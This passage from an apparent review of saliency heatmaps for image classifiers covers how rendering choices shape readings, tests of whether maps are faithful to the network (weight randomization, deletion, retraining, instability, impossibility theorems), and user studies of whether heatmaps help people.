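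Rescaling can also distort comparisons between classes. To see how well a method separates two objects in one photograph, Smilkov and colleagues scaled each class's map to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted one map from the other. If the same pixel is the strongest in both maps, with a gradient of 2.0 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog", it scales to 1 in both and the difference is 0. The pixel looks neutral even though the cat score is 100 times as sensitive to it as the dog score.

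### Enlarging a coarse grid

For a 224 × 224 photograph, the last convolutional layer of many networks has a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Grad-CAM produces one number per cell, and these 49 numbers have to cover 50,176 pixels, so each number covers a patch of 32 × 32 pixels.

Most programs turn the numbers into colours by interpolating, or filling in gradual steps between the centres of neighbouring cells. Copying each number into its patch would produce 49 flat squares instead. If one cell has the value 1 and the next has 0, the interpolated value is 0.75 at 8 pixels from the first centre, 0.5 at 16 pixels and 0.25 at 24 pixels. An outline drawn at 0.5 therefore falls exactly halfway between the centres, where the network computed nothing. The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM heatmap comes from this interpolation, and the grid itself is too coarse to trace the curve of a dog's back.

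Even the 32 × 32 patch makes the heatmap look more precise than it is, because the activation in one cell of a deep convolutional network usually depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the patch beneath it.

### Colour scales

A sequential scale runs in one direction, for example from black through red to yellow, with lightness rising steadily. It suits attributions that start at zero. A diverging scale has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue on each side, such as blue for negative values and red for positive ones.

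A diverging scale works only if the neutral colour falls on zero. If the attributions run from −0.5 to 2 and the program stretches the scale over exactly that range, the neutral colour stands for 0.75. A pixel with an attribution of 0.5 then looks blue, as if it counted against the class. A range from −2 to 2 avoids this but leaves most of the blue half unused.

Rainbow scales such as "jet", long a common choice for heatmaps, run from dark blue through cyan, yellow and red to dark red. Their lightness rises and then falls, so the highest attributions look darker than mid-range ones, and both ends print as dark grey in black and white. The bright cyan and yellow bands can also make gradual changes in attribution look like edges.

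There is less evidence on how much the colour scale matters to people using saliency heatmaps. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested two diverging scales, BWR (blue, white, red) and Coolwarm (blue, grey, red), and one sequential scale, Cividis, a blue-to-yellow scale designed with colour-blind readers in mind. The 455 participants each saw 16 photographs with heatmaps and judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. They were right 51.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

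Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. They were about as accurate as the others, but they were less confident and found the task harder. Labarta and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with a correlation, where 0 means no difference. The gap in how efficient the task felt was 0.25 with BWR (blue, white and red), 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm, so Cividis did worse than BWR despite being designed for accessibility. One possible reason is that Cividis has no neutral colour to mark zero, which matters when attributions can be positive or negative.

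Labarta and colleagues conclude that the colour scale affects how people experience a heatmap but not how well they perform. Their evidence that it doesn't affect performance is weak. Their significance tests compare impaired with unimpaired participants on each scale, but never one scale with another. And when nearly everyone is guessing, any benefit from a better scale would be hard to detect. They didn't test a rainbow scale.

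### Laying the map over the photograph

The usual overlay mixes two colours at each pixel:

displayed colour = (1 − a) × photograph + a × heatmap

Here a is the opacity, between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, pure red turns pink over a white wall and dark red over a black coat. Two pixels with the same attribution therefore get different colours, and on a scale from white to red the pink one looks weaker. Showing the heatmap next to the photograph avoids this problem but makes it harder to match locations.

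Some designers leave colour out and use the attributions to hide parts of the photograph. *SketchXplain* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers with sketches, includes an example in its survey, from a system that recognizes emotions. For a happy face, the picture shows the open mouth and hides the less important parts. Such a mask makes it obvious where the important parts are but doesn't show how much more one visible part matters than another.

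Another option is to multiply the attributions by the pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues observe that this gives simpler and sharper pictures, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the attributions have none.

### How the display changes people's judgements

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) measured how the display affects whether people think a map fits an object. Their 90 participants were 41 college students and 49 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant saw the maps only as heatmaps, only as contour lines, or only as binary masks, which show just the pixels above a threshold. All the maps came from Grad-CAM.

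In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with one object outlined, and nine versions of one map that differed only in threshold or clipping limits. They selected every version that faithfully captured the object, so each trial's result was the number of versions selected, from 0 to 9.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose imperfect maps. Some overshot the object, covering at least 75 per cent of it, but at most 25 per cent of the highlighted area was inside it. Others fell short, with at least 75 per cent of the highlighted area inside the object but at most 25 per cent of the object covered. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 versions when the map overshot and 2.41 when it fell short. For overshooting maps, the average was 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. This is probably because people dismiss faint colours around an object as unimportant, which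 they cannot do with a mask.

The type of display had no significant effect by itself, but it did in combination with how well the map fitted the object. Zhao and colleagues measured fit by dividing the area where the highlight and the object overlap by the total area they cover. When this ratio rose by 0.1, the number of accepted versions rose by about 0.85 for contours, 0.80 for heatmaps and 0.44 for masks. Contours and heatmaps didn't differ significantly, though participants rated contours as more mentally demanding.

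Many readers accept a heatmap that extends past the object, so they can easily miss how coarse Grad-CAM is. An object 20 pixels wide can't fill a 32-pixel cell, so any Grad-CAM map that highlights it will also highlight some of its surroundings.

The clipping limits also influenced the answers. For heatmaps, the lower limit mattered most. For masks and contours, people preferred higher thresholds when maps overshot, because raising the threshold shrinks the highlighted area. A researcher can make the same attributions look better aligned with an object by adjusting a threshold. The study measured only how well the maps appeared to fit the object, not their faithfulness to the model.

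In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) measured diagnostic accuracy. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine, with help from a classifier and its Grad-CAM maps. One group saw ordinary heatmaps, which showed importance on a scale from blue to red. The other saw maps coloured by diagnosis, all red if the classifier had found a fracture and all blue if it hadn't, with stronger colour for more important areas. A physician in an earlier study had suggested that colouring by diagnosis would be more intuitive.

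The group with ordinary heatmaps was 4.9 percentage points more accurate. This is a large effect relative to the variation in accuracy between clinicians (a Cohen's d of 1.0, or one standard deviation). The difference was 9.7 points among clinicians with up to five years of experience. Among more experienced clinicians, it was 4.1 points and not statistically significant. Famiglini and colleagues suggest that the ordinary heatmaps worked better because the doctors were used to their colours.

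The study can't show that colour was the cause, because doctors with ordinary heatmaps received the classifier's verdict as text, while the others had to infer it from the colour of the map. The statistical tests also resampled 16 accuracy scores into larger samples, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. In a second comparison, maps from an earlier, finer-grained layer beat maps from the last layer by 4.1 points, which falls outside the published confidence interval of 4.5 to 5.9 points.

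*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of user studies, found only one other experiment that varied the display. That experiment compared heatmaps with blurring and found no difference in performance. Müller concludes that the effect of the display is probably small.

Work from 2025 has added ideas and criticisms more than firm results. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists commented on five saliency maps for a muscle disease. They objected to red areas outside the relevant anatomy and to a colour scale that seemed "misaligned". Their comments don't show whether the attributions or the rendering were at fault. In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues (2025) worked on showing doctors evidence for both possible diagnoses side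 by side, so that the colours don't have to indicate a verdict. They compared several ways of producing such maps. One that uses a generative model overlapped most with clinicians' own assessments, but this overlap measures agreement with doctors rather than faithfulness to the classifier.

### What a caption must state

Readers can't recover the rendering choices from the picture, so the caption has to supply them. For a photograph of a husky, it could do so as follows:

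| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Method and the output it explains | Integrated gradients for the "husky" score, before conversion to a probability |
| Baseline | A black image |
| Scale | Colours run from −0.02 to 0.02, with the same range for every map in the figure |
| Clipping | Values beyond the 99th percentile of absolute size get the end colours; the largest before clipping was 0.31 |
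| Sign | Red raises the score, blue lowers it and white is zero; each pixel shows the sum of its three colour channels |

For Grad-CAM, which has no baseline, the caption should name the layer and the size of its grid instead.

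## Testing whether a saliency heatmap reflects the network

A heatmap can misrepresent the network even when a good caption explains how it was made. For the OR network, a reader can check any map against three formulas. For a deep network, nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes, or alter the highlighted parts of the input to see whether the prediction changes.

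### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It doesn't use a trained network, so its output can't explain one. Yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly similar to some saliency heatmaps. The paper proposed a test that an edge detector would fail. A researcher computes a heatmap, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the heatmap again for the same image. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned.

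Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked back towards the input, recomputing the map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They compared the maps by rank correlation, which is about 0 if two maps order the pixels in unrelated ways, and by SSIM, which measures how similar two images look.

Maps made with plain gradients and with Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized, so these methods passed. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. It computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass, which produces clean, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

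Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the absolute values of the attributions kept much of their order. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The OR network shows how this can happen. For the input (1, 0) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give (1, 0). If the output weights 1 and −1 are replaced with the random numbers −3 and 2, the attributions become (−3, 0). On a heatmap of absolute values divided by their maximum, both results appear as (1, 0). The second input equals its baseline, so its attribution is zero whatever the weights are. Similarly, with a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit always stays blank, and the digit shows up even if the network's weights are random.

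In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Its Guided Backprop maps also differed, but they still highlighted most of the digit, and someone who saw only the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

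A saliency heatmap can show the edges in an image even when the convolutional network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one small filter of random weights across the image, followed by ReLUs and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

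Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome of the checks depends on the task. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit too. The correct maps for the trained and untrained networks would then look alike, and their similarity would not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since many show a single centred object.

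Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. A network trained on this task was right about 77 per cent of the time. Its Guided Backprop maps highlighted the espresso, while the maps from a random network covered both photographs. Guided Backprop passed, as did plain gradients, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

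Their examples show that Guided Backprop maps can depend on what a network has learned. But for an ordinary photograph of one object, the map may look the same whether the network is trained or random.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized using the test to rank methods. Their first complaint was about SSIM, which depends on how much two maps vary together. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would produce worthless maps, but because the maps would be unrelated, their SSIM would be close to zero, which is nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them in this comparison.

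Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when weights are randomized. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should be blank on both maps. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and random weights give the larger activations a positive total. The weighted total of the smaller activations will exceed it only about 3 per cent of the time. Binder and colleagues also randomized single layers in a network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, and found that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated.

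These arguments explain a contradiction that Binder and colleagues had found on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backprop did badly when they scrambled the weights, but it did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest. They still accept the scrambling test as a check for whether a map responds to the weights at all. They reject it for deciding which of two passing methods is better, and the noise example alone justifies that.

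### Deleting and restoring parts of the input

A map can also be wrong about a network whose weights are unaltered. Deletion tests check for this by removing the parts of an image one at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and recording the network's confidence after each removal. If the map is right, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. Insertion tests start from an empty image and restore the highest-ranked parts first, so if the map is right, confidence should rise quickly and the area should be large. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, credit Petsiuk and colleagues with making these curves popular.

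For the OR network at (1, 1), with 0 as the value of a deleted input, the curves are the same whichever input goes first:

| Inputs deleted or restored | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

If a test stops after one deletion, the output doesn't change, so the test favours the blank map that occlusion gives over the integrated gradients map, (0.5, 0.5). But this test is the same calculation as occlusion, so it can't provide independent evidence for choosing between the two maps. It shows only that neither input is necessary while the other is present. Inserting a single input shows that either one is sufficient, which is a good reason to give credit to both.

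Removing both inputs, one after the other, shows that they matter together. The test still gives the same result for a map of (0.5, 0.5) as for one of (1, 0), because removing the inputs in either order produces the same curve.

Deletion also creates unnatural images, as occlusion does. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change only because the network never saw such images in training.

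### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with deleted pixels, such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy drops, the missing pixels contained information that the others couldn't replace. The researchers repeated the training five times for each heatmap method and each share of pixels removed.

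According to Poolpol and colleagues, several methods did little better in this test than a random ranking. Popular methods also did poorly in later experiments. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* describes one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed, whereas it fell much earlier with Grad-CAM and several others.

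However, the test requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, three times each, for a total of 120 training runs. This was feasible for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

The ranking may also partly reflect how smooth the maps are. One method in the CIFAR-10 experiment did slightly worse than Grad-CAM but caught up once the researchers smoothed its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test persistently favours blurry maps, as does ROAD, a related test that fills the gaps with more realistic values than a constant colour. One plausible cause is that neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a new network can often guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a whole missing patch as easily.

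A more basic problem is that retraining replaces the network under examination. In the earlier example, the model's output is just x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. After x1 is removed, a new network can use x2 without losing accuracy, so a map that correctly highlights only x1 looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not decrease until every redundant variable is gone. Their test therefore shows where a dataset contains information about the labels, but finding out which pixels an existing network uses requires a test of that network.

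### The 2026 breast MRI study

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues showed how much deletion results can depend on what replaces the deleted parts. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They trained a classifier on 792 samples, used 114 for validation and tested heatmaps on the remaining 116. The classifier was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses numbers called attention weights to control how much each patch draws on the others.

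Poolpol and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients. They removed patches of the scans in steps of 5 per cent, either in the order given by each map or in random order. They replaced the patches with extreme black or white values outside the range of the scans or with the darkest value in the scan itself, or they used attention masking, which keeps a patch out of the transformer's computation.

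The table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes. Lower is better.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

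With black patches, every method was about as good as deleting patches at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With the same maps but attention masking instead of black patches, HiResCAM was clearly better than random, and Grad-CAM was much better than HiResCAM. The results most likely differ because black patches are so extreme that they disrupt the classifier about as much wherever they are.

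Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures are better evidence that the replacement changes the gap between a method and random deletion than that it changes the top two places. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead throughout, with overlapping confidence intervals. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion, 0.637 to 0.621, while Gradient Attention Rollout had the lower area over the first 30 per cent of deletions, 0.110 to 0.117. Also under attention masking, the paper gives GMAR, another method based on attention and gradients, an area of 0.412 in one comparison and about 0.446 in another, so small differences should be treated with some caution.

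The choice of class also affected the results. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, while some attention maps are the same for all classes. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made versions of the gradient-based methods that average over the classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention weights, so much of its lead came from being computed for a specific class.

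Grad-CAM surprisingly beat HiResCAM, which its inventors designed to be more faithful. But HiResCAM is guaranteed to be faithful only for certain convolutional networks, and this classifier was a transformer. Grad-CAM's maps were also more diffuse, and a bias towards blurry maps could have helped it, though Poolpol and colleagues didn't test this. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time. As they say, a faithful map should describe a poor classifier as accurately as a good one, but they don't know whether the same methods would win with a stronger network.

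### When methods agree

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found reason for caution about trusting a map just because several methods produce it. They studied 116 learned features in the language model GPT-2 Small. These features are patterns that another program had extracted from the model's activations. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input ranked the features' importance similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80.

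Xie and Al-Moubayed then strengthened each feature and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The correlation between a feature's attribution and the size of its effect was only 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients. None of the three methods reliably predicted which word a feature would favour.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the attributions explained the output of a small classifier attached to the model's activations, while the measured effects were on the language model's own output. Still, methods that share assumptions can make the same errors. In the OR network at (1, 1), gradients and occlusion both give a blank map, although the two inputs produced the whole output.

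### Changes too small to see

Two photographs can look identical to a person and get the same prediction from a network but have very different heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey treat it as well documented that someone can manipulate a heatmap almost at will in this way while barely changing the prediction.

The OR network has a simple version of the problem. At (0.49, 0.50), its output is 0.99 and its gradient is (1, 1). At (0.51, 0.50), the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). The output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient map goes from fully coloured to blank. Integrated gradients barely change in this example, from (0.49, 0.50) to about (0.505, 0.495), because they average the gradient over the whole path from the baseline.

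Both gradient maps are correct, because the function's slope changes between the two points. The instability is a problem mainly for readers who expect the map to describe the photograph in general rather than one exact set of pixel values.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, relate instability to curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. They consider a model that applies one smooth function H to a weighted sum of its inputs. For plain gradients, they show that:

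change in map ≤ (largest value of |H″|) × ‖w‖² × (change in input)

Here H″ is the second derivative of H, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Gentler curves and smaller weights thus give steadier maps. The formula doesn't cover a ReLU, whose slope jumps at a corner, but it suggests that training could make maps steadier without changing the attribution method.

In adversarial training, a network learns from images with small alterations chosen to make it fail. Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing step that slightly blurs the activations in an early layer. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing on three collections of images. From each collection, they used 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

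Adversarial training made the maps more stable when random noise was added to the images, and smoothing improved them further. The other results were less favourable. In the table, relative instability is how much a gradient map changes compared with the change in the network's output scores, so lower is better. A higher ROAD score is meant to indicate a more faithful map. ImageNette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

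| Measure | Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy | ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative instability | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative instability | ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ROAD score | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD score | ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

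Adversarial training worsens relative instability. Smoothing partly reverses this, but the ordinary network still has the best value on both datasets. The gain in ROAD scores is hard to interpret, because blurry maps tend to score better on ROAD and smoothing may well make maps blurrier. On the ten easy classes of ImageNette, the share of wrong answers rises from 3.7 to 33.4 per cent, which few users would accept in exchange for a more stable heatmap.

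A steadier heatmap from a retrained network doesn't explain the original network. Retraining is useful to someone who hasn't yet chosen a network and is willing to give up accuracy, but not to someone who has to explain a network already in use.

### What complete attributions can't settle

Better tests won't remove every difficulty, because there are questions that whole families of attribution methods can't answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Complete attributions, as before, add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline (or its average output over the baselines, if there are several). A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each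 variable, each variable's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem is about questions of the form "What would happen if this variable changed?" A rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise her score. Two models with a single variable x show why she can't learn this from the attribution. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises by 1.5 per unit until x = 0.8 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both. But if x increases to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.9.

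Bilodeau and colleagues generalized this example. They fix an input, a variable and a range around the variable's current value, then choose two ways the model could behave within that range, such as rising and falling. Their theorem requires some baseline values to lie outside the range. It also requires the class of models to include ones that behave in either way inside the range and continue as simple functions made of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks easily meet this second requirement.

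Under these conditions, for any rule that someone might use to guess the behaviour from the attributions:

(chance of a correct guess for the hardest rising model) + (chance of a correct guess for the hardest falling model) ≤ 1

No rule can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof works because any attribution value is compatible with either behaviour. A model's behaviour far from the input can always be adjusted to produce the required total.

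So a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the variable would increase the output. In the OR network at (1, 1), integrated gradients give x1 an attribution of 0.5, but increasing x1 has no effect. An attribution of zero doesn't imply that the variable is irrelevant either. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival, but the values alone can't support that conclusion.

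Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the two conditions in the theorem, and the result limits what anyone can infer from their output. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, which is a different claim.

The guarantee has to hold for the hardest models, and a typical model may be easier, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over simple models, such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the input is 1 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs for about 31 per cent of these models.

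They also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then changed one variable at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input) could do better on the simpler tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate variable, though most people read a heatmap by region.

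The theorem's proof needs only models with a few linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore understates the result when it calls the theorem unsurprising because a simple list of attributions can't be expected to capture a very complex model. *Sum-of-Parts* also presents its own impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated variables, and proposes giving credit to groups instead.

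The theorem does not apply to some questions. The usual attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient by definition gives the effect of a sufficiently small change.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Anyone who can enter a higher income and read the new score can answer the applicant's question without a heatmap. For the OR network, one extra run at (1.1, 1) shows that the output stays at 1. This only works when the user knows which change to test, and a photograph with thousands of pixels can be changed in an enormous number of ways.

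## What people can do with saliency heatmaps

Even a faithful heatmap can be useless to its reader, depending on what they need to know. A radiologist consulting a classifier about an X-ray wants to know whether the bone is broken, while an engineer who has to approve that classifier for hospital use wants to know when it will be wrong. The same heatmap may help only one of them.

Müller divides the tasks in user studies into judging the model and judging the image. In the first kind, people predict the model's output, estimate whether it is right or look for a bias in it. In the second, they identify a bird or look for a tumour, with the model's prediction and heatmap as advice. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf, the correct answer is "wolf" for someone predicting the model's output and "husky" for someone identifying the animal.

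### Opinions and performance

Many researchers ask people how much they trust a model or how well they think they understand it, instead of measuring either kind of judgement. Such ratings are easy to collect, but trust only helps when the model is right. A heatmap that makes people trust every prediction more will get good ratings and also lead them to accept more errors. Müller notes that heatmaps have often raised trust without improving decisions. She also cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people can perform worse with the explanation method they rate higher.

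In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) collected both kinds of data in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Participants rated their understanding of the explanation method three times, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, but fell to 3.5 once participants learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

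Participants were also willing to give up some accuracy for explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

Two studies from 2026 measured only people's opinions of heatmaps. In the one by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 people rated heatmaps from the adversarially trained network with smoothing as more sufficient and trustworthy. People may reasonably prefer these heatmaps, but that is not a reason to trust the network more, since it makes more mistakes than the ordinary one.

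In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write captions for explanation charts, including saliency heatmaps and charts of Shapley values. The 128 participants saw charts with and without captions in seven decision scenarios. On five-point scales, the captions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. But Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not objectively measure what participants understood, so the captions may have made people feel better informed without improving their understanding.

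### What 68 user studies found

Müller's 2024 review covers 68 studies from 52 publications, all of which measured performance. In 47 of the studies, researchers compared people who saw heatmaps with people who saw no explanation. Heatmaps helped in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical tests.

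The task explains much of the variation in how much heatmaps help. When people judged the model, heatmaps helped mostly with wrong predictions. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf and the heatmap colours the snow behind it, people have a reason to doubt the prediction. When people judged the image, heatmaps helped only with right predictions. On a wrong prediction, the coloured area can draw attention to the wrong evidence. In a study of medical images by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps improved doctors' diagnoses when the disease was present, but led them to see disease in healthy patients.

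Heatmaps also helped least overall when people were judging images. Müller's explanation is that a heatmap shows where to look, which is often not the difficult part. Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate age from photographs of faces, and heatmaps made no difference. Most people already know to look at the wrinkles, but not what age the wrinkles indicate. Deliberately distorted heatmaps did no worse than normal ones in this task.

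Heatmaps have helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. In studies by Mac Aodha and colleagues and by Wang and Vasconcelos, learners who saw heatmaps as feedback during training were more accurate in a later test. Truss and colleagues cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images better. This may be because a small defect is hard to find but easy to recognize once someone points to it.

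The choice of heatmap method mattered less than Müller had expected. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of a heatmap, 18 found a difference in performance between versions, 9 found none, and the other 11 didn't compare them. The differences were clearest in a rather artificial task where people had to name an object after seeing only the parts that a method ranked highest.

Still, the choice of heatmap method can matter a lot for a particular task. Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a classifier relied on a false cue. Grad-CAM helped them, but they did no better than chance with integrated gradients.

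### Predicting the model after studying its heatmaps

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, based an experiment with 1,150 participants on this idea. Participants first saw photographs with the model's predictions, and most participants also saw heatmaps. They then had to predict the model's answers for new photographs without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps in the test matters because a map could give away the answer.

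Colin and colleagues measured the usefulness of a heatmap method as a ratio:

usefulness = accuracy of people who studied with heatmaps / accuracy of people who studied without them

The researchers used three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier distinguished two kinds of leaf that look alike to most people. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified. One group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas of a photograph and were unrelated to the classifier. The researchers included this group to check that any benefit came from the explanation rather than from highlighting alone.

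The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions.

| Heatmap during learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Eye-catching areas | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's usefulness is 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34. Its coarse patches are enough to show that the classifier uses the snow. For leaves, where the evidence is in finer details, all four methods help by similar amounts. On ImageNet, none of them helps noticeably, and people who studied Grad-CAM maps did worse than people who studied no maps.

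The ImageNet task included pairs of similar-looking classes, such as two species of fox. A heatmap that colours the fox's head shows where the evidence is, but not what about the head made the classifier choose one species over the other. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024), who worked on this experiment, also distinguishes which part of an image a model uses from what it detects there. He concludes that heatmaps are enough to spot biases in simple settings but do little to help people understand models in complex ones.

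Automated faithfulness scores did not predict which heatmaps would help people. This doesn't discredit the scores, since a heatmap can accurately reflect the network and still leave out what a person needs to know. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but almost nobody could use it.

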